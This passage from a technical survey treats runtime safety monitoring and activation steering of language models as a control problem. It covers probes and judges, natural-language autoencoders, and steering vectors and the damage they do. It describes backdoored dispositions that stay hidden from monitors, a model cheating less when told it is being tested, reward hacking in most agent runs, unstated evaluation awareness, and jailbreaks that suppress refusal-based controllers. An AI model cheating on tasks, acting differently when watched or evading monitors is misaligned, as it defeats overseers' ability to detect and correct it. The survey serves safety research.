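The guarantee is only local. In one of Hermann and Krener's examples, $\dot{x} = u$ and the measurements are $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. Any small movement changes the measurements, so the rank condition holds everywhere. Yet $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ are indistinguishable, because both measurements repeat after a full turn.

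### Dispositions that need a trigger

Some states are observable in principle but invisible under most inputs. Consider

$$\dot{x}_1 = u\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 0, \qquad y = x_1.$$

The measurement $y$ has differential $(1, 0)$. Its Lie derivative is $u x_2$, with differential $(0, u)$, and all further derivatives are zero. When $u = 1$, the two differentials span the plane, so the system satisfies the rank condition at every state. When $u = 0$, the second differential vanishes, and $y$ keeps its initial value whatever $x_2$ is.

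Suppose the state is either $(0, 3)$ or $(0, -3)$. As long as $u = 0$, both produce $y = 0$, so no amount of recording can distinguish them. With $u = 1$, the measurement after one unit of time is 3 in the first case and $-3$ in the second. A weaker input makes the difference slower to detect. At $u = 0.01$, the two measurements move apart by 0.06 per unit of time, so if each reading can be off by up to 0.1, an observer has to wait more than 3.3 units to be sure which state the system started in.

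In a linear system, as Hermann and Krener note, if any input distinguishes two states then every input does, because the output is the sum of one part that depends on the initial state and another that depends on the input. In the example, however, the input multiplies the hidden state, so the hidden state does not affect the output when the input is zero.

A language model can have the same structure. Suppose someone fine-tunes a coding model to insert a security flaw whenever the prompt mentions a certain company. The disposition, like $x_2$, does not change during the conversation, and the company's name corresponds to $u$. On other prompts the model may compute nothing related to the flaw, so its activations would not help predict it. Months of safe readings from a monitor on such prompts would then give no evidence about whether the model has the disposition.

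Tests can hide a disposition too, if the behaviour depends on whether the model is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic, cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task designed to tempt it. Adding one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, but a developer who collected training data for a sensor with that line present would have few examples of cheating.

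The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, because fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for unrelated prompts, whereas $x_2$ in the example has exactly no effect while $u = 0$. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow domain creates strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can recover the domain from them. A developer who can compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning may therefore detect a hidden disposition without knowing the trigger. This comparison works as an audit before deployment, but a runtime controller could not use it to identify which conversation is about to trigger the behaviour.

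### From the full state to a forecast

A developer who runs the model can record every activation and every stored key and value, so $y = x$ and the rank condition holds trivially. The hard part is to use this state, which may contain hundreds of millions of numbers, to predict whether the reply will be harmful, and to do so early enough to intervene.

One direct method is simulation. The developer copies the model's state, lets the model write many continuations, and counts how many are harmful. With 200 continuations of 500 tokens, each check requires generating 100,000 tokens, which is far too slow to repeat at every token. The developer must also guess what the user will write next. Practical sensors therefore replace the simulation with a small function of a few activations.

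Forecasting from partial measurements has some theoretical support. *Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem* (Calvello, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with an observed part and a hidden part. It proves that, under a special case of Hermann and Krener's rank condition, a continuous map takes the observed part's record over a period to its future course, and that a transformer-based network can approximate this map to any accuracy. The theorems assume continuous time, no noise and no outside input. A chatbot violates all three assumptions, so the result makes a learned sensor plausible but does not guarantee one.

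Sampling sets a limit that no sensor can overcome. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the reply will become harmful, given the complete state at token $t$ and no intervention. If $q_{t+1}(y)$ is the probability after the model has sampled token $y$, then

$$q_t = \sum_y P(y \mid z_t)\; q_{t+1}(y).$$

Suppose a reply begins with "Sure" with probability 0.3 and with a refusal otherwise. It becomes harmful 95 per cent of the time after "Sure" and 2 per cent of the time after the start of a refusal. Before the first token, the probability of a harmful reply is $q_t = 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.02 \approx 0.30$. Even a perfect reading of the activations cannot predict the outcome with more certainty at this point, because the model has not yet sampled the token that largely determines it. After that token, the probability rises to 0.95 or falls to 0.02.

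In this case the controller can safely wait, since the word "Sure" does no damage. If an agent can delete files with a single command, its controller may have to act when the probability is 0.3, and so interfere with many runs that would have ended harmlessly. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always chooses the most likely token, which removes the randomness, but most people don't use models this way.

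### Training a probe

The usual small sensor is a probe, a classifier that takes activations as input. A developer first collects replies and has people or another model label each one, for example as harmful ($c = 1$) or harmless ($c = 0$). The next step is to run the texts through the model and save the activations $h$ at a chosen layer. A linear probe then estimates the probability of harm as

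$$\hat{p}(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}},$$

where training selects the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the observed labels most likely. A simpler alternative skips the optimisation and sets $w$ to the average activation for harmful examples minus the average for harmless ones. Finally, the developer chooses a threshold on separate data, above which the controller intervenes. Some controllers go further and use the probe's output as a barrier function, so that the threshold becomes the edge of the safe set.

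The threshold matters because harmful replies are usually rare. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful and that a probe catches 95 per cent of those while flagging 1 per cent of harmless replies. Out of 100,000 replies, it flags 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct. This is tolerable if the controller responds with a mild correction, but a controller that refuses would produce about ten wrongful refusals for each harmful reply it stops. Checking every token increases the number of false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per token, 39 per cent of harmless 500-token replies would raise an alarm if errors at different tokens were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the figure would be lower, but the developer still has to set the threshold using whole conversations.

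Labelling is a further difficulty, because people usually label a complete reply while a runtime probe reads one token at a time. The simplest approach gives every token its reply's label. If only the last 100 tokens of a 500-token reply contain dangerous instructions, the other 400 are also labelled harmful. For a probe meant to detect harm at the current token, four-fifths of these labels are wrong, and the probe may learn to recognise the topic or the style of the opening instead.

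The inherited label, which records whether the whole reply became harmful, is the right target for a probe meant to forecast. With enough data, the output of a sufficiently flexible classifier trained on these labels approaches the probability that a reply with the current activation will become harmful. The labels are still noisy, because sampling from the same opening can produce either a harmful or a harmless reply. A developer can reduce this noise by sampling several continuations of each opening and using the share that become harmful as the label. Activations from the same reply also share a label, so 1,000 replies of 500 tokens supply 500,000 activations but only 1,000 independent labels.

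Some designs don't use token labels. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, assign one label to each text and use only the activation at its last token. They train a separate predictor for each layer, extract the directions that most affect its predictions, and train a final predictor on the projections of all layers' activations onto these directions. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, their combined probe detected false answers in the HaluEval benchmark with 93.8 per cent accuracy, hardly better than the 92.8 per cent of a logistic probe on the best single layer. The difference was larger when they reused directions learned from question answering to detect hallucinations in general, with 84.6 per cent for the best combination and 71.0 per cent for the single-layer logistic probe. A probe of this kind classifies finished text, so a developer who wants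 early warnings would have to train and test it on incomplete replies.

### Activation monitors and text judges

The main alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the text and judges it. For an unsteered model, the text so far and the weights determine the activations, so the activations contain no additional information. A probe can still have an advantage because the model has already done computation that a judge would have to repeat without access to the weights. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries also needs only about 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a judge with 8 billion parameters.

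In experiments by Beaglehole and colleagues, GPT-4o as a judge scored 65.2 per cent on HaluEval, far below the probes. On FAVA, another hallucination benchmark, it scored 66.9 per cent and the best probe scored 68.4, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favoured the probes because they were trained on examples from each benchmark, while GPT-4o worked from a prompt. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

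In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes with judges based on GPT 5.2, using test data that differed from the training data. The nine tasks are based on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, and some require predicting what the model will do next. The probes included linear ones and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. On average, every kind of probe did better than the judges, and so did TF-IDF, a method that counts words, gives rare ones more weight and uses no activations. The researchers caution that the average rests on only seven samples. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from training on labelled examples, and a fair test of what activations add would compare a probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels.

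The strongest recent claim for probes concerns reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high score without doing the task as intended. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. In typical cases, the models reasoned about hidden tests or copied a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

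Goodfire's researchers found a direction associated with hacking by subtracting average activations on simple synthetic code examples. To check that the direction was not specific to those examples, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One described manufacturers designing processors to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image model that hid information it would need later. They report that their probes generalise well beyond the training data and catch hacks that judges reading the chain of thought miss. Overall accuracy is a weak measure of such probes because hacking is so common that a monitor that flagged every run would be right up to 96 per cent of the time. Probes should therefore be judged on whether they clear honest runs as well as on whether they catch hacks that the text conceals.

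A probe adds little when the output already reveals a hack. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reaches this conclusion from an experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts. Most hacks that emerged were low-effort and obvious. The model almost never produced subtle ones, so training had little chance to reinforce them. Probes would become more useful as models improve if more capable agents conceal more than this model did.

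A runtime sensor also has to keep working when the model changes. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, fitted a monitor to an early version of a coding model without using any examples of the model's own hacks. The method compresses the sequence of activations into a low-dimensional state and learns how that state evolves, much as an observer in control engineering tracks a machine. After reinforcement learning had made hacking more common, the unchanged monitor still detected it and located it within the reply. The compressed state moved from ordinary problem solving to reasoning about an exploit and then to writing it, so a sensor that detects the reasoning gives the controller time to act before the model writes the exploit. Training a model against its own monitor is a harder test, since optimisation can make a probe unreliable.

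### Evaluation awareness that the text omits

A probe can only look for properties that someone has thought to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a sensor that needs no such list. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

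$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2,$$

so the text has to preserve what is needed to rebuild $h$. Before this stage, both copies learn from summaries written by another model, which keeps the descriptions readable. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, meaning internal signs that the model was treating a conversation as a test. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any token referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts showed awareness by this measure. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16 per cent in a test of destructive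 actions during coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems. The rate was below 1 per cent in real conversations from Anthropic's chat service.

Nobody can check such readings against the model's true internal state, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they moved in the expected direction. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate in all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic never raised the rate and often reduced it, though some of the differences were within noise. These results support the readings as a relative measure, but the 26 per cent figure depends on the choice of 50 tokens, so it is not an estimate of how often the model treats a problem as a test.

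The same experiments show that a signal can be spread unevenly over a reply. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion in the text more often than the autoencoder detected it. Even tokens right next to the statement often showed no signal. If only 1 per cent of a reply's tokens carry a signal, a random sample of 50 tokens misses all of them about 60 per cent of the time. Labelling every token of such a reply as aware would mislabel almost all of them.

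Other properties can be read early and for long stretches. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, descriptions of the model's activations referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, early enough to give a controller ample warning. References to other languages stayed near zero. By contrast, when the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, the descriptions mentioned both options but no decision. The answer also changed with small details of the prompt and with numerical differences between runs, so a confident forecast from those activations would have been unjustified.

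Natural language autoencoders are too slow and too unreliable to serve as the sensor in a control loop. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, and the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the conversation. General themes are more reliable than specifics, particularly when they recur over several tokens. The method is better suited to audits, where a developer can use it to find candidate properties and then train probes that detect them with little compute.

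### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

A direction that predicts a behaviour need not influence it. In the simplest case, one part of the activation causes the behaviour and another part is only correlated with it. A probe on the second part may be highly accurate, but adding to that part does not change the behaviour.

Even when a probe uses the right part of the activation, its direction can be a poor one for steering. Suppose that harmful and harmless replies differ on average by $\delta = (1, 0)$ in a two-dimensional activation space, and that within each group both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If both groups are Gaussian and equally common, the most accurate linear probe has the direction

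$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto (1,\; -0.9),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The second coordinate doesn't differ between the groups. The probe gives it weight because it helps to cancel noise in the first. Steering along $w$ would push the second coordinate almost as hard as the first, although harmful and harmless replies have the same average there.

Control theory offers a way to find parts of a state that are active without affecting the output. For a stable linear system, the observability Gramian is

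$$W_o = \int_0^\infty e^{A^\top t}\, C^\top C\, e^{A t}\, dt,$$

and $x^\top W_o x$ is the total energy of the output that follows from state $x$ when the input is zero. If this is close to zero, the state hardly matters, however large its entries are. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, apply the idea to Mamba2, a state-space language model. They multiply the squared activity of each state channel by the squared weight with which the output reads it. A channel with activity 10 and output weight 0.01 scores 0.01, while one with activity 1 and weight 1 scores 1. By removing the half of the channels with the lowest scores, they raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about one point on a standard text. A probe could easily find a pattern in a channel of the first kind, but an actuator that pushed on it would achieve little. Their score counts only the immediate effect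 on a layer's output, so it cannot show whether a channel matters for safety.

The direct test of causation is to change the activations and compare the effect with that of adding a random vector of equal size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the rewarded even numbers. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference at that token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers, as the user had asked, more often than it did with a random vector. A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time, so a description can identify a plan without giving a reliable way to change it.

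Interventions can also show that two apparently related behaviours have different causes. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) gave four open models questionnaires about their attitude to risk and tasks in which they could take risks. They built steering vectors in nine ways and applied them in both settings. Vectors derived from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed behaviour in the tasks in none of 40. Vectors derived from the models' own choices in the tasks changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons, but left the questionnaire answers within the range produced by random vectors.

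Only vectors based on explicit task instructions affected both self-reports and behaviour, and much of that effect came from wording. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions linked to particular kinds of words, mostly words for quantities, 32 per cent of the effect on behaviour remained. The directions that changed self-reports were nearly orthogonal to those that changed behaviour. Combining one of each with opposite signs could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse. This worked in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A developer who trains a sensor or steering vector on a model's self-reports may therefore get a direction that has no effect on its behaviour.

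A control loop can use one direction as its sensor, to predict a behaviour, and a different one as its actuator, to change it, so a developer can choose and test the two separately. BRT-Align, Karnik and Bansal's method, instead searches for the change to the activations that most improves the sensor's reading. If that reading depends partly on features that accompany harm without causing it, the search can improve the reading and leave the reply as harmful as before.

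## Fixed and conditional steering vectors, and what they damage

The simplest steering methods use a single direction in activation space. A developer finds the direction in advance by comparing two sets of texts, and during generation the controller adds it to the activations, removes it or keeps it within limits. This takes very little compute. A refusal vector can defeat nearly every attack in a standard test, but it can also stop a model from answering harmless questions or solving school arithmetic problems. Later methods try to avoid this damage by making the change depend on the activation.

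### A direction from two averages

Let $D_+$ be a set of activations recorded at one layer while the model shows some behaviour, and $D_-$ a set recorded while it does not. The difference-of-means vector is

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{h \in D_+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{h \in D_-} h.$$

What the two sets of texts have in common cancels out, leaving their average differences, including any that the developer did not intend. The choice of texts therefore matters a great deal. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) builds a refusal vector by comparing prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers, taking the activation at the last token of each. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses harmful prompts in both sets, so that the vector captures refusal more than the harmful topic. Contrastive activation addition, another common method, runs the model on multiple-choice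 questions with one of two answers attached and takes the activation at the answer letter.

Suppose a developer wants a vector for formality in a two-dimensional activation space. Two formal replies have activations $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 6)$, which average $(4, 5)$. Two informal replies have activations $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$, which average $(1, 1)$. Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives the vector $r = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

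*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction in the residual stream mediates refusal, though later researchers have argued that several directions contribute.

### Adding, projecting out and capping

A controller can use a direction in three basic ways. It can add a multiple of the vector, project the direction out so that the activation has no component along it, or cap the component at a threshold $\tau$:

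$$h' = h + \lambda r, \qquad h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v, \qquad h' = h - \min(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0)\,v.$$

The third formula is activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). Despite its name, it sets a floor, raising any component below $\tau$ and leaving other components unchanged. Replacing the minimum in the formula with a maximum gives a ceiling. The table applies all three operations to two activations, using the formality vector with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 3$, where the reading is the component $v^\top h$.

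| Operation | $h = (2, 1)$, reading 2 | $h = (4, 2)$, reading 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Add | $(3.5, 3)$, reading 4.5 | $(5.5, 4)$, reading 6.5 |
| Project out | $(0.8, -0.6)$, reading 0 | $(1.6, -1.2)$, reading 0 |
| Cap | $(2.6, 1.8)$, reading 3 | $(4, 2)$, reading 4 |

Adding a fixed vector moves both activations by $(1.5, 2)$, although the second was already formal enough. The shift does not depend on any measurement, so this is open-loop control. Projecting out and capping measure the component along $v$ and correct it, so they are simple forms of feedback. The next section covers a different interpretation, in which ordinary steering vectors also count as proportional control.

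Sheng and colleagues found that open-loop steering can make a model resist jailbreaks but badly damage its other abilities. They added a refusal vector to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and attacked them with seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Gemma-2-9B resisted 25 per cent of the attacks without steering and 99 per cent with it. But the share of harmless questions it answered in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, fell from 82 per cent to 6 per cent. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 79 per cent to zero. Its win rate against the unsteered model in AlpacaEval, which compares written answers, fell from 50 per cent (equal quality) to 3.5 per cent.

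### Deciding when to push

Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the vector only to prompts that look harmful. It compares the activation with a reference direction $c$ for harmful prompts and sets

$$u = \begin{cases} \lambda r & \text{if } \cos(h, c) > \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A search over labelled examples chooses the layer and the threshold $\theta$. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon and colleagues obtained layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25. The search had not included maths problems, and CAST treated most of them as harmful. Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 74.6 to 0.4 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 82.9 to 1.1 per cent. Sheng and colleagues independently measured zero for all three of their models. Neither group developed CAST. Adding maths questions to the harmless examples would probably fix this failure,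 but users will always ask some kind of question that the developer left out.

XSTest, the usual test for over-refusal, barely detected the problem. In experiments by Sheng and colleagues, Llama with CAST answered 90.0 per cent of the test's harmless questions, against 92.4 per cent without steering. These questions, such as how to kill a computer process, resemble dangerous ones, so the test can miss refusals in domains that have nothing to do with danger.

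AlphaSteer replaces the threshold with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes the push from the activation:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

Let the columns of $H_b$ be the activations of many harmless prompts. Steering leaves all of them unchanged exactly when $\Delta H_b = 0$, which means that each row of $\Delta$ is orthogonal to every harmless activation. The vectors with this property form the left null space of $H_b$. Sheng and colleagues find it from the much smaller matrix $H_b H_b^\top$, which has the same null space because

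$$x^\top H_b H_b^\top x = \lVert H_b^\top x \rVert^2$$

is zero only when $x$ is orthogonal to all the columns of $H_b$. If the columns of $U$ are the unit eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ with eigenvalue zero, then $P = UU^\top$ projects onto the null space and $PH_b = 0$. Any matrix $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$ therefore satisfies the condition, and $\tilde{\Delta}$ remains free to deal with harmful prompts. Regularised least squares selects it so that $\tilde{\Delta} P H_m \approx R$, where $H_m$ contains the activations of harmful prompts and every column of $R$ is the refusal vector $r$.

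Because these columns are identical, the solution has the form $\Delta = r s^\top$ for some vector $s$. The push always points along $r$, and the number $s^\top h$ sets its strength. For example, suppose harmless prompts have activations $(2, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, so the null space is the second coordinate axis. If a typical harmful prompt has activation $(3, 2)$, then $s = (0, 0.5)$ gives it a strength of 1 and both harmless prompts a strength of 0. The protection extends only to prompts whose activations resemble the harmless sample, so an unusual harmless prompt at $(3, 1)$ receives half of the full push. A disguised harmful prompt at $(3, 0.2)$ receives only a tenth of it.

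It is also approximate even there. Activations from thousands of varied prompts tend to spread at least a little in every direction, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero, and Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. Their results are still far better than those of a fixed vector or CAST. The table gives percentages for two of their models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: jailbreaks resisted | Llama: XSTest answered | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: jailbreaks resisted | Qwen: XSTest answered | Qwen: GSM8K |
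|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 0 | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 |

AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, where it stopped 63 per cent of attacks that write the request in a cipher. The fixed vector stopped all of them, so AlphaSteer probably steers encoded requests too weakly because they look unlike the harmful prompts it was trained on. Sheng and colleagues did not test the method on reasoning models.

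### Steering towards a helpful alternative

A refusal vector usually produces a short, standard refusal. Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to make the model refuse and then offer something useful, such as an explanation or a safe way to pursue a related goal. It uses a second vector, the average activation for explained refusals minus the average for bare ones. Both kinds of reply are refusals, so this vector may still contain part of the refusal direction. Kwon and colleagues subtract that part:

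$$v_{\text{alt}}' = v_{\text{alt}} - \frac{v_{\text{alt}}^\top v_{\text{ref}}}{v_{\text{ref}}^\top v_{\text{ref}}}\, v_{\text{ref}}.$$

Steering begins only if the prompt's activations have a positive cosine similarity with the refusal direction, averaged over all layers. At token $i$ of a reply that can be at most $T$ tokens long, the two strengths are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right).$$

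For Llama-3.1-8B, $T$ is 512. By token 128, the push towards refusal has fallen from 1.5 to 0.75 and the push towards an alternative has grown from 1.0 to 1.5. The schedule depends only on the token count, so after the initial decision the controller runs open loop and cannot respond if the explanation starts to reveal dangerous details.

Over four sets of harmful prompts, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative from 22.4 to 61.1 per cent. But among all replies with an alternative, the share with unsafe content also rose, from 8.6 to 18.0 per cent. Because replies with an alternative had become three times as common, those with an unsafe alternative went from about 2 to about 13 per cent of all replies. This count leaves out harmful replies that offer no alternative, so it does not give the overall change in harm. The refusal vector does help limit unsafe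 alternatives, since steering with the alternative vector alone made 24.9 per cent of them unsafe. On Qwen2.5-7B, which already offered safe alternatives in 84.3 per cent of replies, ALTSTEER lowered the rate slightly, to 83.1 per cent.

The condition for steering works well on harmless prompts. When it triggered steering on Llama, the prompt was harmful 96 per cent of the time, and GSM8K scores hardly changed. But it missed 23 per cent of harmful prompts, probably the worst ones, because it measures how strongly the model already tends to refuse. A jailbreak that suppresses this tendency also prevents the controller from acting. Consistent with this, ALTSTEER didn't raise Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, which went from 93.5 to 92.3 per cent. It improves refusals that would have happened anyway and offers little protection against attacks that stop the model from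 refusing.

### Capping along the assistant axis

Lu and colleagues used capping to keep a model in character as a helpful assistant. They had three models play 275 roles, such as *consultant*, *ghost* and *jester*, and answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. They used a judge model to keep only the replies in which the model fully adopted the role. They defined the assistant axis as the average activation in the model's default state minus the average over the roles. This axis closely matches the main direction along which the roles differ.

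In simulations of ordinary use, the models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when conversations were about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where a reply fell. Drift made harmful behaviour more likely but did not determine it. The correlation between the position in one turn and the rate of harmful replies in the next was between 0.39 and 0.52. The roles *angel* and *demon* lay about equally far from the assistant, but *demon* led to more harm.

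Capping an activation at one layer had little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped it at 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of all the readings they had collected, which is close to the average for default replies. This cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores in instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time on the unsteered models, so about a quarter to a third would still succeed. These figures may somewhat overstate the benefit, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the layers and the threshold.

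A threshold calibrated in one language can be wrong in another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, whereas two independent English extractions had a similarity of 0.969. The default state in all 30 other languages lay below the English threshold, so a controller calibrated in English would alter typical replies in each of them and shift activations furthest in the languages with the least text online. Yoo and colleagues measured only where the activations lie, so it is unknown how much capping would harm those replies.

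The English axis transferred to other languages better than the threshold did, and was still useful when added as a vector. In nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant end cut harmful answers to a role-play jailbreak from 51 to 23 per cent, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own.

### When a stronger push does something else

Steering with vectors relies on the assumptions that a larger multiple of a vector produces more of the same behaviour, and that the sum of two vectors produces both behaviours. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both assumptions in common language models. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each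 steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third task.

A few neurons are enough to see how this can happen. If $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, the combination

$$\max(0, \alpha - 2) - 2\max(0, \alpha - 3) + \max(0, \alpha - 4)$$

is zero up to $\alpha = 2$, rises to 1 at $\alpha = 3$ and is zero again from $\alpha = 4$ onwards. A network with four such combinations, centred on different strengths, could respond to one direction in four ways. Similarly, a neuron that computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1.5)$ ignores the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but responds to their sum.

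Hewitt optimised for vectors with these properties, so his result proves that they exist but is little evidence of how often an ordinary difference-of-means vector behaves this way. He replies that averages of activations are no more natural than trained vectors, and that trained vectors steer better. The objection still has some force for a developer who uses averages, but less for one who trains a controller by gradient descent, since the training could find such a direction without anyone intending it.

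The effects of ordinary vectors also depart from linearity, but less severely. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to adopt other identities. Steering further made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. In ALTSTEER, with the initial refusal strength at 0.5, raising the alternative vector's initial strength from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of replies that offered an alternative from 28 to 72 per cent. Raising it further to 1.5 reduced the share to 67 per cent.

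Hewitt grants that additive steering works well in many cases, and two other studies from November 2026 support this. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, therefore treats each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using the passages that activate them most and the tokens that their outputs promote. The selected neurons' vectors steered open models about as well as vectors from trained methods, without labelled examples.

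Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggests why. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the same word, "John", both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

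The other study concerns an edit that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, made to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit greatly improved the small model's maths, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself in loops. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that it amounts to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. If $W$ is an MLP's output matrix and $a$ its input, adding $v s^\top$ to the matrix gives

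$$(W + v s^\top)\,a = Wa + (s^\top a)\,v,$$

which has the same structure as AlphaSteer. ZhiW and colleagues improved the result further by training $s$ while keeping the direction fixed.

This is consistent with Hewitt. Any smooth function is close to linear for small changes, and a developer who tests a vector at a moderate strength keeps it only if it works. Problems are more likely when a controller increases the strength automatically or combines vectors that nobody has tested together. The developer then has to test the whole range of strengths that the controller can use.

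### Vectors that weaken refusal by accident

A vector for an unrelated trait can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and measured the attack success rate on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. Depending on the trait, steering raised the rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The changes were typically below 15 points for plain requests and much larger when the prompt also used a simple jailbreak template. However, the self-awareness vector alone raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 4 to 42 per cent, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80.

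The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Sycophancy made models more compliant, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them refuse more. The geometry was far more informative. If a steering vector $v$ makes an angle $\theta$ with the refusal direction, adding $mv$ changes the activation's component along that direction by

$$m\,\lVert v \rVert \cos\theta.$$

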